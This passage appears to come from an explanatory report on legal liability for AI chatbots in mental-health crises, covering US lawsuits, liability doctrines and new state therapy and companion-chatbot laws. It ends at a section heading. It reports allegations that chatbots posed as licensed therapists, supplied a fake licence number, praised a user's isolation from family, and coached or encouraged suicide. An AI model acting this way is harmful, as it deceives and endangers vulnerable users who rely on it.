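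Routinely recommending chatbots carries a further risk for a health service. Refoua and colleagues warn of a two-tier system in which better-off people see therapists and everyone else gets software. If clinics treat patients who have a chatbot as already partly cared for, they will feel less pressure to shorten waiting times.

A doctor can help without recommending any product. Ruth's doctor could have asked about suicidal thoughts, explained what an AI assistant is likely to miss, given her the number of a person to call if things got worse, and booked a ten-minute call for May. Ruth had stopped phoning her sister by then, and the call would have been a chance to ask why.

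## Who is legally responsible today when an assistant fails someone in danger?

If Ruth's doctor had carelessly missed that she was suicidal, Ruth or her family could sue under malpractice rules that courts have applied for generations. The law is much less certain about what the maker of her assistant owes her. American judges have let some claims over chatbots go forward, but none is known to have decided after a trial whether an AI company was liable for a user's suicide.

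Two families' lawsuits have shaped the argument so far. In one, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. She alleged that Character.AI had programmed its companion chatbots to pose as "a real person, a licensed psychotherapist, and an adult lover", according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). The companies argued, among other things, that the US Constitution protected the chatbots' output as free speech. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, including the claims for wrongful death and deceptive practices. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

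The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good reason to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's ruling therefore remains a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and other courts do not have to follow it.

*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, concerns a general assistant. Adam Raine, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT as a study aid and died by suicide in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that his parents allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but didn't end them. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT did not cause his death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years, according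 to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Suppose Ruth had harmed herself on the evening she asked about the rota, survived, and sued in California, as the Raines did. Her lawyers could consider several legal claims.

### Negligence and the duty to act

In a negligence claim, Ruth would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this contributed to an injury the law compensates. Her lawyers would want to base the claim on something the assistant did. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a 23-year-old student to isolate himself from other people, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Ruth's assistant did something similar when it praised her for no longer calling her sister. She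 would find it harder to sue over its failure to react to her remark about the autumn, because the law rarely requires anyone to rescue another person. Either way, she would struggle to prove causation, because the company could point to her separation, her poor sleep and the long wait for therapy as other causes.

A company with no duty to rescue can acquire one by volunteering to help. Under the rule in most American courts, anyone who provides a service they should recognise as necessary for someone else's safety must do so with reasonable care. They are liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if someone is hurt because people relied on the service. Suppose Ruth had nominated her sister as her contact in ChatGPT, and her sister had stopped checking on her because no alert came. If OpenAI's reviewers had carelessly dismissed a clear warning, Ruth could argue that she would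 have been better off without the feature. OpenAI would answer that it had promised very little, since it tells contacts that the feature is not an emergency service. Reliance would be even harder to prove if the assistant had only displayed a helpline number.

A duty to protect can also arise from a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patient. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked campus police to detain him, but they let him go, nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.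 California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against an identifiable victim.

*Tarasoff* would be of limited help to Ruth because she threatened nobody else. In 1978 a California appeals court refused to extend it to a psychiatrist who hadn't warned a suicidal patient's parents. But a therapist who carelessly fails to prevent a suicide can still face a malpractice claim. In 1988, in *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the state's Supreme Court held that pastors without a therapist's licence had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a professional. The court worried that such a duty would deter people from offering or seeking counselling.

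*Nally* is probably the most difficult precedent for Ruth, because it concerns an unlicensed helper and a person in danger of suicide. Her lawyers could reply that a pastor gives his own time to a few people, whereas a company designs, tests and sells a product to millions. The court's worry about deterring help also applies less to a company that could make its product safer without withdrawing it.

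### Defective design and failure to warn

Product liability lets Ruth avoid part of this argument. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product is responsible for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once a plaintiff shows that the design contributed to the injury, the maker has to justify the design.

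The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed the consumer expectation test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, it is strong evidence that a safer design was feasible, although blocking every conversation about self-harm would also cut off people who wanted help.

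The main obstacle is that strict liability covers products, and courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who became severely ill after relying on a mushroom guide, because the information in the book wasn't a product. In *Garcia*, Conway separated the app from its ideas, treating Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks. An assistant's replies are harder to classify, because flattery that runs through millions of conversations looks like a design feature, while a single piece of bad advice looks more like the information in a book.

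A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the maker knew or should have known about and that ordinary users wouldn't recognise. Ruth would have to show that an adequate warning would probably have changed what happened. The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues would weaken this claim, because its warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less without reliably changing its influence on them. The same result would strengthen her design claim, since it suggests that a warning label alone can't make a flattering assistant safe.

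### Unlicensed practice

Every US state limits who may practise medicine or psychology, and the state or a licensing board usually enforces these limits. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot called Emilie. When an investigator described feeling sad and empty, the chatbot allegedly offered to book an assessment, claimed to be a licensed doctor and supplied a fake Pennsylvania licence number (Michigan Public, 2026). The state wants a court to stop such chatbots from posing as licensed professionals (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*).

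Ruth's assistant never claimed a licence, so she would have to argue that its conversations amounted to practice. In a suit filed in October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it planned how their daughter should come off her anti-seizure drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Companies can rebut this argument more easily when a conversation is about distress, because they can describe it as coaching, life advice or support.

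An individual can sometimes use a licensing law indirectly, through a doctrine called negligence per se. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety statute can count as carelessness if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight OpenAI cases, and the plaintiffs in four of them use theories of this type. They still have to prove that the violation caused the injury.

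### Consumer deception

State consumer laws prohibit businesses from misleading people about things that matter to their choices. An attorney general can usually seek penalties and a change in conduct without proving why any particular person died. A deception case is therefore the simplest route for a state, but the state has to identify a statement or omission that would mislead a reasonable consumer. A general statement about caring for users may be too vague.

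In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its suit alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn that it could be dangerous, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry.

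The states have reason to expect that such suits can change a company's behaviour, or at least cost it a lot of money. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But penalties generally go to the state, so Ruth might get nothing from a successful case. A company could also correct a misleading advertisement without making its assistant safer.

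### What companies argue in their defence

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and the death. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails with a duty to prevent suicide, and for wrongs that left a person unable to control the impulse. Many courts now give more weight to whether the suicide was foreseeable. A family doesn't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause, and in California it only has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death.

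Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts could therefore help either side. They make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but if he told ChatGPT about them, they also made the danger easier to foresee. Tech Justice Law, which filed three more suits in October 2026, says one of the people who died, a 15-year-old, had no history of mental health issues. If so, OpenAI would lose one of its arguments from *Raine*, but that wouldn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death.

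A company can argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's words, so a court can't punish it for them. In *Garcia*, Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Even if the output is speech, some harmful speech has no protection. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. But Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting it. The free speech defence is weaker against a suit about memory, age checks or alerts than against one based on the assistant's opinions.

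Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It would protect a forum if another user had encouraged Ruth to isolate herself. An assistant composes its own replies, so the company looks much more like the source of the information. The company might still argue that the assistant draws on other people's writing and the user's prompts. That argument is weak when the assistant writes an original message praising Ruth for not calling her sister, but stronger when it repeats a web page.

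OpenAI has also cited its terms of use and misuse of its product in its defence, Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Terms that place responsibility on the user can limit some claims when the user is an adult. In California, such terms can't excuse fraud, deliberate injury or gross negligence, and makers generally can't use them to avoid strict liability for injuring a consumer. Minors there can also usually cancel contracts. Misuse is strongest as a defence when nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI would have trouble showing that suicidal conversations were unforeseeable, because it has estimated that more than a million users a week have them. However, a user who deliberately got around a safeguard might receive less in damages.

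### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with eleven other California cases in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Grouping cases lets one judge handle shared questions about evidence and law, but each family still has to prove its own claim. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. The litigation could last for years.

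Other cases test whether a company's responsibility extends to people who never used its chatbot. The estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself, according to the plaintiffs' firm Edelson PC (2026). In April, a judge refused to pause or dismiss a related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, so both cases can proceed (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling addressed overlap between courts, not whether OpenAI was liable.

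The father of Jonathan Gavalas has filed a similar suit against Google, alleging that Gemini drew his son into an imagined war and coached him to suicide. Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. OpenAI gave much the same reply in *Raine*. If courts accept repeated referrals as reasonable care, companies will have little legal reason to find out whether anyone follows them.

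| Case | Company's main reply | Latest stage, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | The chatbot's output is protected speech | Most claims survived in May 2025, then the parties settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases grouped with it | ChatGPT did not cause the death and repeatedly urged him to seek help | Before trial, with no ruling on liability |
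| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | The case overlaps with one in state court | Allowed to continue in April 2026, with no ruling on liability |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | Gemini identified itself as AI and gave crisis referrals | Filed in March 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits against OpenAI | No duty to warn police, and AI conversations are protected speech | Motion to dismiss filed on 18 November 2026 |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | OpenAI defends ChatGPT's safety | Filed in June 2026 |
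| Eight more states' suits against OpenAI | Its protections for young people lead the industry | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

### Does looking for danger create a larger duty?

The Tumbler Ridge suits raise a problem for every company with a crisis detector. In June 2025, OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. The company did not tell the police, and she opened another account. In February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself.

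*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI over the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI has said the threat fell below its threshold for doing so.

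One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, relies on the *Tarasoff* line of cases and argues that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for its user. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and treats this as a reason it owes no therapist's duty. Pennsylvania, by contrast, treats pretending to have a licence as a wrong.

If OpenAI had not monitored conversations, Stacey would lose his most damaging allegation, that its staff saw the danger, and the Raines would lose their claim about what its systems detected. A company that monitors conversations creates evidence that it knew about a danger, and by intervening it may also be undertaking to help. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to monitor less, or to keep humans out of the process.

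The worked example of a crisis detector shows how perverse that could be. The company missed 285 of 1,500 people at risk, including 135 whose alerts its reviewers had dismissed. Each of those 135 could cite a record of an employee's mistake. A company with no detector would miss all 1,500 and have no such records, even though it had done far less to protect them.

Ignorance is often no defence, because negligence covers dangers a company should have known about as well as those it knew about. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Crisis detection is now common among the large AI companies, so a company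 without it would find the omission hard to defend, and in a design claim the omission could itself be the defect.

That reply is stronger for Ruth than for the families in Tumbler Ridge. She used the product, so she can sue over its design without proving that anyone at the company had noticed her. People whom a user attacks can bring product claims too, but to claim that the company should have warned the police, they must show that it had a duty to control or report the user. What the company knew may be central to whether it had that duty. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argued that it had no duty and could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

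Legal responsibility can depend on actual knowledge. In a 2018 case against the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the state's highest court held that a university must take reasonable steps when it knows that a student has recently attempted suicide or has stated plans or intentions to do so. Staff who aren't clinicians don't have to infer from vaguer signs that a student is suicidal. The court found that MIT had no duty to the student. It based the rule on the relationship between universities and students, so the rule doesn't bind an AI company.

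If another court borrowed the rule, it would have to decide whether a company knows about a message that a classifier flags but no employee reads. Courts usually treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but they have no settled rule for automated flags. If only a human's knowledge counted, a company could lower its legal risk by removing its human reviewers, who are best placed to correct the software's mistakes.

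Congress dealt with a related problem when it passed Section 230. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because Prodigy screened them. An earlier court had been more lenient toward a service that didn't screen posts. Section 230 now protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith, but it doesn't clearly protect a decision about whether to alert Ruth's sister, since that doesn't involve removing anything. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Yahoo had been careless in a voluntary effort to remove posts, but it let the plaintiff sue over Yahoo's specific promise to remove them. A company that advertises a crisis feature in detail may therefore take on more legal responsibility than one that runs the same feature without advertising it.

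Federal rules require online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. Providers have some protection from suits over those reports, which makes reporting less risky, but they can still reduce what they must report by not searching. Washington State's protection for crisis centres comes closer to solving this problem, because it covers good-faith decisions only when staff follow approved procedures. AI companies that detect suicide risk have no comparable general immunity.

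The Tumbler Ridge judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty. On 3 December 2026 she ordered that most of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that a federal law against disclosing users' communications applied to ChatGPT. The order may make companies more worried about what their records will reveal, but turning off a detector wouldn't remove that evidence, because the conversations exist whether or not anyone has flagged them.

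In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and give his chat logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation, while her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. The interim order doesn't establish that OpenAI owed her damages, but it shows that a court can require a narrow precaution against one allegedly dangerous user before deciding what the company owes everyone else.

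A broad duty to warn could also encourage companies to send the police many more false alarms, if it made them liable for every missed threat but not for mistaken reports. Such reports could deter people from confiding in an assistant, a risk that critics of *Tarasoff* raised about therapy.

### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems supplied online. American courts are still arguing over whether software is a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial update after that date can bring them under the new ones, so a company that replaces its model every few months will probably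 come under them before long.

An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". If Ruth lived in the EU and a psychiatrist could document that the assistant had worsened her depression, she might have a claim even without a physical injury. Feeling sad or humiliated after a conversation wouldn't be enough.

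The directive also makes some things easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person suing shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability. The court would still have to consider Ruth's separation and everything else happening in her life, and the company could rebut any presumption.

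The distinction between products and ideas could complicate claims in Europe as well. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. AI companies could argue that an assistant's advice is information too. Ruth's lawyers would reply that a newspaper prints the same column for everyone, while her assistant wrote its answers for her, remembered what she had told it, and was too ready to agree because of how it had been trained.

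## What do the new AI therapy and chatbot laws require, and do they reach general assistants?

Product liability law mostly applies after someone gets hurt, but American states have also begun to tell companies in advance what their chatbots may do. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Two kinds of law matter most for people in distress. Therapy laws restrict AI offered as mental health care, and companion laws require safeguards in chatbots that form relationships with their users. The maker of Ruth's assistant sells it as neither a therapist nor a companion, so whether a law covers it often depends on one or two words in the statute.

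Published lists of the AI therapy laws differ. A guide from an app maker, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), lists six states: Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado and Maine but leaves out Utah, which allows such chatbots under certain conditions. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists eight states, including Maine and Delaware but not Colorado.

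Colorado and Maine are both among the states with new AI therapy laws. Maine's governor signed its law on 13 April 2026, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Colorado's governor approved one on 3 June. Colorado and Tennessee restrict what people claim about an AI system but don't forbid companies to offer one, so their laws are not bans.

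The table sets out eight of the therapy laws, followed by the two earliest companion laws.

| State | Trigger | Prohibited | Required | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Can a person sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offering therapy to the public | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Client's written consent before a therapist uses AI on a recorded session | $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | No right in the Act |
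| Rhode Island | Offering therapy to the public | As in Illinois | Similar consent rule for therapists | None stated for the ban itself | Executive Office of Health and Human Services | No right in the Act |
| Vermont | A company or other entity offering mental health services | Services that no human professional provides | Professional review of AI-assisted services | $10,000 per violation, under consumer law | Attorney General | Yes |
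| Maine | Offering therapy to the public | As in Illinois | Professional review of AI treatment plans | Set by unfair trade law | Attorney General and licensing boards | Possibly, under unfair trade law |
| Nevada | Providing an AI system in the state | Claims that it can give professional care, and systems "specifically programmed" to give it | No further duty on AI companies | $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | No right in the Act |
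| Tennessee | Developing or deploying an AI system | Presenting it to the public as able to act as a mental health professional | Nothing further | $5,000 per violation | Attorney General, under consumer law | Yes, according to the bill summary |
| Colorado | Wording in an AI system's advertising, interface or outputs | Implying that it is equivalent to a therapist or as confidential | Client's written consent before a therapist uses AI to record a session | None stated in the Act | None named in the Act | Not stated |
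| Utah | Supplying a mental health chatbot | Selling users' data, or using their messages to target advertising | Telling users that it is AI | $2,500 per violation | Division of Consumer Protection | No right in the chapter |
| New York | Operating an AI companion | Operating without a crisis protocol | Crisis referrals and regular notices that it is not human | $15,000 per day | Attorney General | No right in the law |
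| California | Operating a companion chatbot | Operating without a crisis protocol | Crisis referrals, notices and annual reports from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured users, through the courts | Yes |

### Laws that require a human professional

Under an Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed in 2025, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This ban covers "therapy or psychotherapy services", a phrase that isn't limited to clinical or professional settings, so it could in principle apply to AI therapy offered to someone at home. The Act does limit "therapeutic communication" to those settings, but that term belongs to its rules for therapists who use AI.

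Illinois defines those services as ones provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. A state lawyer could argue that the assistant provides a service to "improve" Ruth's mental health, since it talks to her about her sleep and her separation most nights and its replies are meant to make her feel better. The company would answer that the definition covers only services intended for that purpose, and its assistant is for general use. It could also cite the exception for self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, though a conversation written for one person doesn't fit the word "materials" easily.

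The company probably has the better argument. If every paid service that improves someone's mental health counted as therapy, the Illinois law would also ban many yoga classes. The result might be different if the company advertised the assistant as help for depression, because it would be openly offering the service.

The Rhode Island General Assembly borrowed most of this wording for its *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026), but the Act's definition covers only diagnosis and treatment, and omits "improve". That makes it easier to argue that the Act doesn't cover Ruth's assistant. A state agency can write further rules and investigate companies that offer AI therapy, but the Act sets penalties only for breaches of confidentiality. It took effect on 22 June 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare*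 (2026).

Vermont requires a human professional, but not always a licensed one. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) counts peer support providers and "nonlicensed" psychotherapists as mental health professionals. It defines mental health services as those delivered "through therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". Reassuring someone in distress can be a therapeutic communication, and Vermont, unlike Illinois, doesn't limit the term to clinical settings. But a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment.

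Because of the word "and," Vermont's law probably doesn't cover Ruth's assistant, which comforts her but doesn't usually diagnose her or choose her treatment. The law would be more likely to cover an assistant that told her she had major depression and drew up a treatment plan. It also gives individuals the rights they have under Vermont's Consumer Protection Act and preserves any other claims they may have, such as negligence.

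Maine's law resembles Illinois's. According to the law firm Orrick, it makes exceptions for approved research and for AI that certain federal health agencies have authorised, and a violation may count as an unfair trade practice.

### Who answers for AI that a therapist uses?

These laws also divide responsibility between therapists and the companies that supply their software. An Illinois therapist who uses AI for notes or other support takes "full responsibility" for its outputs. In Rhode Island, the therapist is responsible for clinical judgement and reasonable oversight, but not for the vendor's design or the system's outputs. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* likewise protects therapists from liability for defects that are the fault of the developer or deployer. Those companies remain subject to consumer protection law.

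Rhode Island's approach is fairer to a therapist who can't inspect the model, though a patient may then have to work out whether the software or the therapist's supervision failed. Illinois gives the patient one person to hold responsible and therapists a strong reason to be careful about what they buy.

Rhode Island's Act goes further and requires some of what professional guidance elsewhere leaves voluntary. If a client mentions that they use AI on their own, the therapist may discuss it and advise them, and is responsible for monitoring the client's safety, intervening when necessary, and discussing the software's risks. If the clinic finally saw Ruth and she mentioned her assistant, her therapist would bear part of the safety burden for a product the therapist hadn't chosen and couldn't change.

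### Laws about claims

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) places two separate bans on AI providers. They may not state or imply that their systems can give professional mental health care, or knowingly program the systems to make that claim. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it.

Ruth's assistant passes both tests. Its maker has never called it a therapist and has trained it to help with almost anything, from holiday rotas to bereavement. The word "specifically" exempts it, however much Ruth talks to it about depression.

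Nevada's wording could discourage good safety work, because the more carefully a company trains its assistant for conversations about suicide or psychosis, the more easily a regulator could argue that it has specifically programmed the assistant to provide care. The company could reasonably reply that recognising danger and suggesting a crisis line isn't professional treatment. Legislators could have removed the doubt with an exception for crisis safeguards, but the Act exempts only self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care and administrative tools for clinicians.

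Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. This criticism is strongest for products such as Therabot, which did well in a trial with staff supervision. Nevada also forbids clinicians from using AI directly in a patient's care, so a clinic there couldn't offer such a product under similar supervision.

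Under Tennessee's one-sentence rule, a person who develops or deploys an AI system may not "advertise or represent to the public" that it is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. LexBlog (2026) reports that the sponsor, Senator Page Walley, wanted to make clear that only humans can be such professionals. At a committee hearing, Senator Bo Watson worried that the words "develops or deploys" could apply to developers separately and hold back innovation. The company behind Ruth's assistant complies with the law as long as it doesn't mention therapy in its marketing.

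But suppose the assistant itself told Ruth that it could be her therapist. In Tennessee, the company could argue that a remark in a private conversation isn't a representation to the public. In Nevada, the state would have to show that the company knowingly caused or programmed the assistant to say this. Colorado is stricter, because its ban covers the system's "outputs" as well as its advertising, and doesn't mention knowledge. Colorado also forbids wording that would lead a reasonable user to think their data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. People can easily make that mistake even if they don't believe the chatbot is a therapist.

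Colorado's rule has a large exception for self-help, coaching, journaling, safety planning and similar wellness tools that don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A company could add that disclosure and argue that its assistant is such a tool. As introduced, the bill would also have allowed only regulated professionals to offer psychotherapy, according to LegiList's *HB 1195*. The enacted version has no such ban on companies, which explains why some lists of state bans include Colorado and others don't.

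Laws about what a chatbot can claim to be suit cases like Emilie, the Character.AI chatbot that allegedly gave Pennsylvania's investigator a false licence number. They do little for Ruth, who knows her assistant is software and relies on it anyway.

### Utah's permission with conditions

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how their suppliers behave. Its law is the most likely of the therapy laws to reach a general assistant, because its definition of a mental health chatbot includes what "a reasonable person would believe". Ruth's nightly conversations are similar to those she might have with a therapist, so the law would cover her assistant if a reasonable person would believe that it can provide therapy or "help a user manage or treat mental health conditions". The "help a user manage" test is easy to meet, and millions of people already use assistants this way.

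The company could argue that legislators wrote the law for dedicated products, and that a general-purpose tool shouldn't count as a mental health chatbot just because some people use it as one. A court might accept that, but the company couldn't win simply by showing that it never advertised therapy, though it probably could in Tennessee.

If the Utah Code did apply, the assistant would have to tell Ruth it was AI before her first use, whenever she asked, and at the start of any conversation after a gap of seven days. Since she writes most nights, she might never see the notice again unless she asked. The data restrictions would help her more, because the company couldn't sell what she typed or use it to decide which products to advertise to her. A court could make a company that broke these rules give up the money it had gained, and could order that money paid to injured consumers.

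These compulsory rules do not require the chatbot to detect that someone is in danger. Utah instead rewards voluntary safety work. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a supplier can write a safety policy, file it with the state and use it as a defence if the state accuses it of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. The supplier must also document its models and training data, and must have been following the whole policy at the time of the alleged violation.

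The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how users can report harmful conversations, how the system responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm, and how the supplier puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The supplier must test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, with the aim of ensuring that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. This standard is demanding because few trials have compared chatbots with good individual therapy.

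The defence is a small safe harbour. It doesn't cover fines under the data and disclosure rules, and it wouldn't stop Ruth's family from suing for negligence. When a supplier files, it must also state the "intended purposes" of its mental health chatbot. The maker of a general assistant would hardly want to file, because that would concede that it makes such a chatbot and might also affect its position under medical device law. The scheme therefore most clearly benefits companies that already accept they provide mental health support.

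### Companion laws and the definition of a companion

Twelve states have AI companion laws, according to Tobey and colleagues. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to AI, to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis or mental health services.

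New York and California define a companion differently. New York's definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. To qualify, a system must remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions without prompting, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Ruth's assistant remembers earlier sessions and keeps up a personal dialogue, but its maker could deny that it asks many unprompted emotional questions or that it was designed to simulate a relationship. New York also exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

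California's definition depends on what a system can do, so the company's aims matter less. An assistant that has discussed Ruth's separation with her for four months can plainly sustain something like a relationship. California excludes bots used only for purposes like customer service or productivity, but Ruth's assistant helps with her rota and comforts her in the same conversation. She has a better argument in California than in New York, though she would still have to persuade a judge that the assistant meets a user's social needs.

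Five of the laws due in 2027 have wider definitions. Tobey and colleagues report that the laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* describes Nebraska's law as covering any conversational AI service. These definitions fit a general assistant far more easily than "companion" does.

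Apart from Hawaii's, all the companion laws exempt chatbots for business purposes or other narrow functions. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the technology industry has had a large part in drafting many state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. If so, a law whose definition seems to include ChatGPT or Gemini may not bind OpenAI or Google in practice.

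### What a crisis protocol would do for Ruth

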